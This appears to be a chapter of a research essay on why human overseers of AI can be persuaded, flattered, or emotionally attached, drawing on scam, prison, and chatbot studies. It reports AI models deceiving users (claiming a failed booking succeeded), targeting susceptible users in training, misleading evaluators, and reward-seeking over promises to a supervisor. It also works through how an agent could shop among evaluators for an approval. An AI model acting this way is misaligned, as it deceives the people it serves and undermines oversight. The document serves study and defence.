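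A tester who does not understand a model's explanation has to say so, perhaps several times and in front of colleagues. If this feels like admitting incompetence, the tester has a reason to pretend to understand. A team can make questions less embarrassing by requiring them, for instance by having reviewers record their questions and the answers with every approval.

### A robot at the dormitory door

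The people in these studies were dealing with other people, and they might find it easier to be rude to a machine. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to help it get in. It got help from 3 of 16 people who were alone and 10 of 14 groups. When the robot was instead inside and asked to be let out, 4 of 10 people who were alone helped.

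Booth and colleagues report that when the robot posed as a delivery robot from an invented food company, 16 of 21 people who were alone (76%) let it in, compared with 19% without this disguise. The difference is too large to be chance, even in a small experiment. A delivery gives people an ordinary way to be helpful, and refusing would keep someone from getting their food.

Booth and colleagues describe the problem as overtrust, an unfounded belief that the robot is not deceptive or dangerous, but this does not fit all of their results. Eight individuals and seven groups recognised that the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of those 15 helped it anyway. If they thought of a bomb before helping, they saw a reason to refuse and didn't act on it, which is not overtrust. Some may have thought of it only afterwards, though.

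*Automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), reports that only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter. This may be the most useful detail for oversight. The others may have thought about whether the robot seemed harmless or what it needed, but neither gives it permission to enter. A reviewer who gets an agent's request for database access could make the same mistake by asking whether the agent has a good use for the data before asking whether it is allowed to have it.

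The students were not guards, and nobody had told them to keep robots out. Robots were also a novelty in 2017, so some students may have helped out of curiosity. Professional reviewers should do better than 76%. But the experiment gives little reason to expect people to stop being polite as soon as they see that they are dealing with a machine.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Unlike the robot, which only asked for help, a language model can argue. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and others of what happens when professionals question a model's answer. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and 72 consultants who had tried to check the model's answers.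 In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include those who never challenged the model.

When a consultant asked GPT-4 to justify a conclusion, it usually produced more figures and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, the model apologised, praised the consultant's judgement and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendliness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

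A model that keeps defending a bad recommendation puts pressure on someone who dislikes conflict. A human colleague would eventually get tired or embarrassed, but a model can go on indefinitely, so the argument ends only when the person stops. Randazzo says users may accept an answer because they are persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough". The model's apologies and praise may have a similar effect. A consultant who is told that their objection was a good one may feel they have won the point and let the matter drop, although the recommendation has not changed.

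Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the task may not have had a correct answer and that the model was old. He adds that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor. The objection about the task is a good one, because if the recommendation was reasonable, it was appropriate for GPT-4 to defend it. A model that abandoned sound conclusions whenever a user disagreed would be useless. The model's age is less reassuring. GPT-4 may not argue the way current systems do, but the 2026 debate experiments show that newer ones can be considerably more persuasive.

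The apologies and flattery are harder to defend than the persistence, because they gave the consultants no reason to accept the recommendation. An overseer can separate argument from pressure by checking whether each reply contains new evidence on the point in question. The study is better evidence of the model's behaviour than of its effect on the consultants, because Walsh does not report how many gave in or how many would have chosen the same brand without the extra arguments.

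Kellogg and her colleagues advise users to check facts outside the chat. This brings in independent evidence and is also socially easier, because a person reading a company's accounts does not have to disagree with anyone and can return to the chat with a decision instead of another question.

### Small favours at a New York prison

Prison staff resemble AI overseers more than students or university employees do, in that they know some of the people they guard will try to manipulate them. In June 2015 two prisoners, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, after two staff members had done them favours. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a long report on the case a year later.

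Gene Palmer had been a correction officer for more than 25 years. Matt gave him paintings and told him about other prisoners' wrongdoing. Palmer told police that in return he gave Matt paint, brushes and other privileges. Each exchange was small, and the information probably made Palmer's job easier, so he could regard the arrangement as good prison management. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian supervisor in the prison tailor shop, became close to both prisoners. She brought them food and small gifts, and eventually tools.

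As well as creating goodwill, the favours gave the prisoners leverage. Once an employee has broken one rule for a prisoner, the prisoner knows something that could get the employee fired, so refusing the next request is riskier than refusing the first. The favours also weakened the prison's checks. Palmer once carried a package of meat from Mitchell to Matt without having it inspected, and tools were hidden inside. He said he had not known about them. He knew he was breaking the rules, but he had come to see such errands as harmless, so he was mistaken about what he was helping with.

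The corrections department had already investigated a complaint that Mitchell was too close to Sweat, but it found too little evidence and left her supervising prisoners. Gate officers were also lax about searching employees' bags, and the Inspector General blamed a wider complacency about basic security. Investigators looking for proof of an improper relationship will often find none while the favours are still small. Routine bag searches would have had a better chance of stopping the tools, because they do not require anyone to suspect a colleague.

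This is one case, and people studied it because it ended badly. Many officers presumably accept a drawing from a prisoner and never do anything worse. Researchers have examined the exchange of favours in laboratory bribery games, which are mainly relevant to deciding whether to rotate staff.

An AI company can't forbid its overseers to accept help from AI the way a prison can forbid gifts, because help is what the systems are for. An evaluator may get more useful favours from a model in a week than Palmer got from Matt in years, all of them legitimate. None of the experiments above measured whether people feel they owe a machine anything in return. Until someone measures this, a company could take the simple precaution of not letting people approve requests from the same AI agent that helps them with their own work.

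## Attachment and loneliness

An overseer who owes a system nothing may still hate the thought of losing it. A tester who has worked with the same model every day for six months may enjoy its company more than that of some colleagues. If the tester then finds evidence that the model should be withdrawn, reporting that evidence means giving up the model's company.

### Attachment, liking, reliance and loneliness

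Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular person or system that makes losing them hurt. Liking something only means enjoying it, so someone can like a café and hardly mind when it closes, because there is another nearby. Reliance means needing something to get a job done. An accountant who relies on a spreadsheet program would be annoyed to lose it but would not grieve.

A simple test of whether people are attached to a system or merely rely on it is to offer them a replacement that does everything better. Those who are attached will want the old one back.

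Loneliness is the feeling of having less companionship than one wants. It makes attachment more likely, because a lonely person has more to gain from any friendly contact. But a lonely person may not be attached to anyone, and someone with a busy family life can still become attached to a system at work.

### How a bond changes judgement

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability p that a system is deceptive. Missing a real deception would do harm M, and accusing an honest system would do harm F. A detached overseer should report the suspicion when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. An attached overseer who expects a report to end the relationship has something else to lose, whether or not the suspicion is correct. If that loss feels as bad as B, the overseer will report only when

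pM > (1 − p)F + B.

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false accusation, so M is 10 and F is 1. The detached overseer reports any suspicion above 9%. If losing the system feels twice as bad as making a false accusation, the attached overseer reports only when the suspicion passes 27%. In signal detection terms, this is a change in response bias. The attached overseer may not notice it, because a 20% suspicion will seem too weak to report.

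A bond can also reduce sensitivity, if people avoid bad news or explain it away. Victims of romance scams do both. In these scams, a swindler poses as a lover online, often for months, and then asks for money. *The online dating romance scam* (Whitty and Buchanan, 2015) reports interviews with 20 people who had believed in such a relationship, four of whom had lost no money. One victim cut off a close friend who had correctly said that the relationship was a scam. Another, Lucy, could not believe that a criminal had written such kind messages. She wondered whether the man had been sincere at first and someone else had later taken over his account.

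Some victims remained attached to the swindler even after accepting the evidence of the scam. Some were more upset about losing the relationship than the money, however much they had lost. Two said they would pay to continue the relationship even though they knew it was false. Vera kept talking to the swindler after the authorities told her about the scam. She said she wanted her money back, but she also cared about him and would be "all alone again" without him. Interviews with 20 people can't show how common such reactions are, but they show that a correct warning is sometimes not enough to make a victim break off contact.

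Sorell and Whitty (2019) argue in *Online Romance Scams And Victimhood* that love relaxes the usual standards for weighing evidence. A good partner gives the other the benefit of the doubt and helps in an emergency, so the victim of a romance scam often behaves as a lover should, but on the basis of false beliefs. An overseer attached to an AI system could make a similar mistake, excusing its odd behaviour out of loyalty and thinking this only fair.

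Sorell and Whitty would let others block an adult's payments only after advice has failed and the losses have become unaffordable, because blocking them seems to deny the adult's right to make their own choices. A company can step in sooner when an overseer becomes attached to an AI system. The decision about the system belongs to the company, so it can give that decision to somebody else at the first sign of trouble.

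### The traits of romance-scam victims

*Do You Love Me?* (Whitty, 2018) compared 200 British victims of romance scams with 10,723 people who had never fallen for a mass-marketing fraud. Everyone filled in the same questionnaires online. The table compares Whitty's predictions with the results.

| Characteristic | Prediction for victims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Middle-aged | Confirmed: 63% were 35 to 54 |
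| Sex | More often women | Confirmed: 60% were women |
| Impulsivity | Higher | Confirmed for acting rashly under pressure and for seeking excitement |
| Addictive disposition | Higher | Confirmed |
| Trust in others | Higher | Confirmed |
| Education | Lower | The reverse: victims were better educated |
| Kindness | Higher | The reverse: victims were less kind |
| Greed | Higher | No significant difference |
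| Seeing oneself as trustworthy | Higher | No significant difference |
| Belief that luck or fate controls one's life | Higher | No significant difference |
| Knowledge of cybersecurity | Lower | No significant difference |

Together these characteristics accounted for about 35% of the variation in who had been a victim. That is a lot for a survey, but the characteristics include age, sex and education, so personality alone explains less.

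The result for trust seems to contradict the fraud studies that found no clear difference, but those were too small to detect a slight one. With 200 victims and a very large comparison group, a survey can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so romance-scam victims may be only slightly more trusting than other people. (The summary of Whitty's paper calls them "more trustworthy", which is a different trait and one on which they did not differ.)

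The kindness result probably reflects people's social lives as much as their character. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether people phoned friends who were ill and whether they had recently helped a neighbour. Someone with few friends would score low however kind they were. Whitty suggests that victims may have had fewer people to help them check a profile, or that the swindlers had cut them off from others. The survey did not measure loneliness, so it offers only this indirect sign that loneliness matters.

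In *Who can spot an online romance scam?* (2019), Whitty asked 261 people to judge 20 dating profiles, half of them fake. They correctly judged about 67% of each kind (d′ of about 0.9). People who believed strongly in ideas such as romantic destiny were less accurate. Impulsive people were more accurate, contrary to Whitty's prediction, even though they are more often victims. They may see the warning signs as well as anyone but find it harder to stop once they have feelings for someone. The experiment could not test this because participants only looked at profiles, without forming a bond.

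### Depression and unmet social needs

Studies of fraud in general measure loneliness more directly, although most of the frauds involve no relationship. *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (Lichtenberg et al., 2013) used a national American survey in which 4,400 older people said whether they had been victims of fraud in the past five years. About 4.5% said they had. Respondents also answered questions about depression and social needs, such as having people to talk to, belonging to a group and feeling appreciated.

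The Center for Retirement Research's *Loneliest Seniors Vulnerable to Fraud* reports that 14% of the most depressed people with the least satisfied social needs had been defrauded, compared with 4% of older people overall. That is more than three times the rate, but using these traits to pick out likely victims would still wrongly flag about six people for every one correctly identified.

The evidence on depression is stronger than the evidence on social needs. The survey measured depression in 2002, before the frauds that people reported in 2008, so the frauds cannot have caused it. But Shang and colleagues note that up to 60% of people with depression in later life also have mild cognitive impairment, which might explain their losses instead. The survey asked about social needs in 2008, after the frauds, and a victim may have lost friends because of the fraud. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective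 Prediction of Fraud Victimization* cites research in which financial exploitation came before psychological and social decline.

### A month of conversations with a warm AI

Researchers have now studied attachment to AI with random assignment, which avoids much of this uncertainty. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials by AISI and the University of Oxford with 3,534 British adults. The researchers altered the internal workings of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and took a personal interest in the user.

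In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half the conversations were meant to cover emotional and personal topics, and half British public policy. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The warm versions' advantage in liking shrank over time, while attachment to them grew. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Participants also rated each week how sad they felt at the end of their conversations. Those with a warm version scored 6 points higher on average than those with a cold one, and their sadness grew faster.

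Sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all the conditions, so a cold manner or a dry subject did not reliably prevent it. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. An overseer might not notice a bond with an AI system until somebody proposes to retire it.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had higher sadness ratings than those who didn't (65.6 compared with 35.9). Some were surely just being polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. The comparison of odds is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

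About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. Warmth contributed only modestly to this pattern, with one more person showing it for every 23 who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one.

Moderate warmth had the greatest effect on attachment, and the warmest version put people off. On the researchers' scale, the typical model released in 2025 was just over halfway from the unaltered Llama to the version with the greatest effect. Ordinary assistants may therefore be warm enough for people to bond with, even if nobody designed them as companions.

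Participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, which is reassuring for oversight because it suggests their attachment did not inflate their opinion of the AI's work. However, nobody asked them to look for mistakes or deception.

Warmth did change what participants believed about AI. Those who talked with a warm version saw it more as a friend and less as a tool, by 14 points. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation. Repeated conversations with a warm system could therefore make an overseer more open to its appeals for compassion.

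### Who became dependent on ChatGPT

Averages like these don't show which people are most at risk. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that looked into this. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured emotional dependence, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most participants had very little, with an average of 1.45 after the first week.

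Dependence at the end of the trial was higher among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day and among those who had used companion chatbots (products that play a friend or partner) before. It was also higher among people who trusted ChatGPT more, saw it as a friend or thought it shared their emotions, and slightly higher among older people. The analysis adjusted for how dependent people were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk and reported their trust only at the end, so dependence may have caused the heavy use and the trust.

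A general tendency to become attached to other people predicted greater loneliness at the end of the trial, but it did not predict who became dependent. Heavy users also ended up lonelier, even after adjustment for their loneliness at the start. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how ChatGPT itself affected loneliness.

The researchers also assigned topics to some participants. Those assigned personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, became less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among people who talked for a long time each day, impersonal topics, such as how history had shaped technology, were associated with greater dependence.

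This seems to conflict with the AISI trial, in which emotional conversations increased reliance on the AI by 8.6 points compared with political ones. But the two trials made different comparisons, and AISI's measure of reliance included practical matters like following the AI's advice. Neither trial suggests that people can avoid attachment by discussing only impersonal topics with an AI.

### Emotional trust and a request

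Neither trial tested whether people who feel close to an AI are more likely to do what it asks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer. For seven days, 22 people texted with a university employee and a system built on language models, believing both were human. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

The participants trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% installed the app it suggested, compared with 18% for the human. The difference in trust was clearest for emotional trust and the sense of connection. The AI also seemed more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

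The difference in compliance was only six people. Since everyone dealt with both partners, it could easily be due to chance unless everybody who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have found the app more useful. The human partners had just six hours of training and were doing this as part of their normal jobs, so they may have tried less hard than a real swindler.

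The participants also didn't know that one partner was an AI, whereas an overseer always does. After learning the truth, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Knowing from the start might have prevented that friendship, but many people in the AISI trial were sad to stop even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Customers' attachment to an AI has already affected a company's decision about it. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model used in the trial with MIT, from ChatGPT. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as better at most tasks, but many users demanded GPT-4o back, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

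OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

Some of the protesters relied on GPT-4o but weren't attached to it. They had built their work around it and were angry that it had disappeared without notice. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to keep paying customers happy. But the people who grieved for the old model even though they could use a more capable one were fairly clearly attached to it.

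The users who protested were attached to a model with a known weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Bringing back an old chatbot for subscribers is a small concession, but a company that had to withdraw a dangerous model might face the same protests, and employees attached to the model might side with the protesters.

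### Whether overseers resemble these users

None of these studies looked at people whose job is to test or approve AI systems. Levy, Yang and Pelrine report in a September 2026 paper that the eight researchers they surveyed disagreed about how well emotional bonding would work on AI company staff.

One reason to expect testers to form bonds with a model is how much time they spend with it. Participants in AISI's main trial spent about two to three and a half hours with the AI over the whole month, and a tester may spend that long with a model in a day. In the trial with MIT, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Nobody knows whether the effects keep growing with much longer use or level off.

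Overseers can also want company from an AI. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants before the main trial, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems like ChatGPT. Heavy users of AI were far more likely to have done so. Overseers are heavy users almost by definition, although people who use AI all day for work may want less of it outside work.

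The job should also give overseers some protection against attachment. They look for faults, and they see a model fail much more often than ordinary users do. They don't go to it for comfort, and many of them work with a series of fresh copies and new versions that don't last long enough to become familiar. But this protection may be weaker than it seems, because letting the AI remember earlier conversations made little difference to attachment in the AISI trial. Wiping a model's memory between sessions would probably not stop an overseer from becoming attached to it.

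The risk also depends on the overseer's task. A rater who compares unsigned answers has no particular system to become attached to, unlike a tester who spends months with one model or a manager who has used an earlier version as an assistant every day. Overseers on secret projects may also be more at risk because they can't discuss their work with friends or family. Among people who engaged with a scam, those who consulted nobody lost money more often.

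An overseer's attachment to an AI system probably matters most when their verdict could lead to losing the system. Reporting that a model has deceived its testers, unlike marking a wrong answer in a spreadsheet, may lead the company to retrain it beyond recognition or shut it down. Before giving someone a decision like that, a company could ask how they would feel if the system were gone tomorrow. Some people will be too embarrassed to answer honestly, and others won't know how they would feel until it happens.

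A company can also reduce what an attached overseer stands to lose. If it keeps the weights of retired models, as Anthropic has promised to do, an unfavourable report need not mean losing the model for ever. This lowers B in the formula above, so the overseer needs less suspicion before speaking up. Moving overseers to another system before a strong bond forms might reduce B further, but their replacements have to learn the system from the beginning.

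## Why the most persuadable evaluator matters more than the average one

None of the traits examined so far predicts very well which overseers a deceiver will fool. Whatever the reason, some evaluators will still approve more bad work than their colleagues, and how much this harms a company depends on what they are judging. The average error rate of bridge inspectors is most of what a highway authority needs to know, because bridges can't choose their inspectors. But a swindler with a list of phone numbers looks for the most lenient clerk, and a capable AI might do the same. Training can have a similar effect even when the model isn't looking for a lenient evaluator.

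### Twenty evaluators and one bad case

Suppose a company has twenty evaluators. Nineteen of them wrongly approve 2% of the bad cases they see, and the twentieth approves 30%. If the company sends each case to one evaluator at random, the chance that a bad case gets through is the average of the twenty rates:

(19 × 0.02 + 0.30) ÷ 20 = 0.68 ÷ 20 = 3.4%.

Now suppose that an AI agent can take a refused request to another evaluator, and then another, and that one approval is enough. A bad request fails only if all twenty refuse it. Each of the nineteen refuses with a probability of 0.98 and the twentieth with a probability of 0.70, so

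chance that all twenty refuse = 0.98¹⁹ × 0.70 = 0.681 × 0.70 = 0.477.

The request therefore gets through about 52% of the time. If all twenty evaluators had an error rate of 2%, it would get through 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are independent, but real evaluators have similar training and blind spots. The chance of fooling at least one of them would be only 30% if every case that fooled one of the nineteen also fooled the twentieth, and 68% if no case ever fooled two people. An agent that learned from each refusal could do better still.

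The table adds a case where the agent can choose its evaluator and knows which one is persuadable. It also adds a team with the same average error rate but no outlier.

| How a bad case reaches the evaluators | All at 2% | Nineteen at 2%, one at 30% | All at 3.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company picks one at random | 2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The agent picks one | 2% | 30% | 3.4% |
| The agent can try all twenty | 33% | 52% | 50% |

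When the agent can choose whom to ask, the most persuadable evaluator makes it almost nine times as likely to succeed as the team's average suggests. When the agent can try everybody, that evaluator matters much less. A team with the same average but no outlier does nearly as badly, because most of the damage comes from repeated attempts. Screening out the persuadable evaluator would only reduce the agent's chance of success from 52% to 32%, so the company should first make a refusal binding on whoever sees the request next, or require a second approval. It also has a reason to keep records of past approvals from agents, since they would reveal whom to ask.

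### How training can favour what persuadable raters like

The agent in this example is trying to get its request approved. A model in training can learn to exploit its raters without any such aim, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reinforces whatever the raters approve of. Since people rate answers slowly, developers usually train a second program, the reward model, to imitate the raters' verdicts and supply most of the scores. An answer that appeals to a rater's weakness earns reward just as a correct one does.

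A trait can even spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which reward depended only on the hidden quality of an action. An added trait became more common during training when it tended to occur in better actions, and rarer when it tended to occur in worse ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

Whether training favours flattery that only a few raters like depends on whether the model can tell raters apart. Suppose a share s of raters give a flattering answer g extra points, and the others take off l points. A model that can't tell who is rating it gains by flattering everyone only if

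s × g > (1 − s) × l.

If 2% of raters are susceptible to flattery, flattering everyone raises a model's average score only if the extra points each susceptible rater gives are more than 49 times as large as the deduction each other rater makes, which is unlikely. But a model that can tell raters apart can flatter only the susceptible ones, which raises its score whenever they give any extra points for flattery. The share of susceptible raters then affects only how often the model has a chance to learn to do this.

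Mild flattery may work even on the average evaluator. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data, in which human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

### Models that learned to target susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to treat people differently. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated users who talked with it and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated.

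At first, all the users rewarded bad behaviour in some way, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made most users sensible. In a therapy-like setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and only the susceptible ones gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. The background descriptions implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions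 did not mention gullibility, as long as they still differed in some way the model could learn.

The model's targeting of susceptible users made the problem hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as it had before training. Checking a random sample of users would not have been reliable either, because a sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing no susceptible users.

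Williams and colleagues tried two fixes:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into each round, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it did improve the model's scores on the safety tests. A company relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.
- **Filtering.** A second model read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before they could influence training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to talk users out of making one. The filter had trouble recognising this subtler behaviour as harmful.

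In another test, the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. An overseer who read this reasoning might well notice the willingness to deceive, but probably wouldn't find a stated plan to win good ratings.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

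No real person rated anything in these experiments, which is their main weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without telling them which were which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each piece of code, and could run it. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

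For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people judging this kind of answer, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. Training with them made the language models' answers barely more accurate, if at all, but evaluators approved the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often and judged them less accurately.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Evaluators who made more mistakes |
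|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

With the specialised reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, so they had not become lazy. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. That code was harder to read, and faulty programs more often passed the students' few simple tests. On the questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

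Most evaluators got worse, including nine of the ten students. If these results are right, a company can't protect itself just by finding its one persuadable evaluator. In the example of the twenty evaluators, both the 2% and the 30% would rise.

However, the results on the questions are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code. (Carroll also co-led the experiments on user feedback.) During training, the code cut the texts to about a tenth of their average length. According to Chandna and colleagues, this left 86–88% of the examples without enough information to work out the right answer. The reward models never saw the texts. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and it was rewarded for answers that sounded correct.

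Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. They did not repeat the tests with people, so they can't say how convincing the remaining wrong answers would have been. They also did not retrain the programming model. The code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too, but they write in the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less, though that result comes from ten students and is only just statistically significant.

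In a reply published with that version, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the texts from the specialised reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They add that cutting texts short is common outside the largest companies. But their paper presented the training as standard practice and mentioned neither choice, so the critics are right that it doesn't show what ordinary, well-run training does.

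The experiments show what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. A company can fix this for a reading test by giving the evaluator the text. It will be harder to fix for a proof or a security analysis that no available evaluator can check.

### Models that try to please their grader

A model can exploit a weak grader without knowing that it has one. In a LessWrong comment, Meinke (2026), a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gives the example of a simulated boat that learned to earn reward by spinning, although its program had no concept of reward. Meinke calls this kind of unintended success reward-hacking. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn reward and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may behave well, for instance if it decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice.

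Reward-seeking is hard to detect because seeking a good grade and trying to do good work usually lead a model to behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that its grader favored one behavior and OpenAI's leaders favored the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy does what it believes its grader favors, the model is following the grader.

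The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a single training run with no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. Its choices between these other parties changed much less, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

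They then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version of the model was more honest than the earlier one when it thought the grader valued honesty, and far less honest when it thought the grader wanted results. If human evaluators have the same effect, one who is known to be strict would accurately report that the model had improved with them, but we could infer little from that report about how the model behaves with a lenient colleague.

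That condition is far from certain, because the grader in the documents was an automated program, and nobody tested whether o3 forms similar beliefs about individual people. The tasks were also mostly short, and the evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by vigji reported that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

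The failed replication may mean that such training does not generally produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues, having needed many attempts to get the method right, had warned that a null result on a new model could also mean the invented documents had not worked properly. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training tasks favour reward-seeking, because working out what earns reward helps in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure such pressures in real training, which should eventually be more conclusive than arguments from toy models.

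### Whether this happens with real raters

Simulated users may be easier to tell apart than real ones. The researchers gave them distinct backgrounds and made their ratings follow a pattern, while real people are inconsistent and rarely describe their own weaknesses. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority has to give exploitable ratings. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a model could recognise this minority from a few ordinary messages.

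Paid raters are also protected because, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who chat with the model before they choose are an exception, because their messages reveal information about them. Reviewers who supervise the same agent every week are even more exposed.

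There is little evidence that deployed systems target the most persuadable users. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered people in general rather than targeting a few, which is probably why the problem was noticed so quickly. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. But those platforms offer companionship, so they may attract more vulnerable people. A model that had learned to target a small minority would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

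The large British persuasion experiment also gives reason to doubt that a model would gain much by changing what it says to each evaluator, since tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But that offers little protection if the model can choose whom to ask, because the agent in the example could give the same argument to all twenty evaluators until one accepts it.

Developers combine the verdicts of many raters, which is the best reason not to worry about a single one. One susceptible person in a thousand has almost no influence on an average, and the inequality above shows that a model that can't tell raters apart would usually lose by catering to that person. But averaging does not remove mistakes that most raters share, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. It also fails if susceptible raters are concentrated in one subject. If only one rater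 in a hundred is susceptible, but that rater checks all the answers about tax law, then the subject identifies the rater. A model can then learn to mislead people about tax law while staying accurate on everything else.

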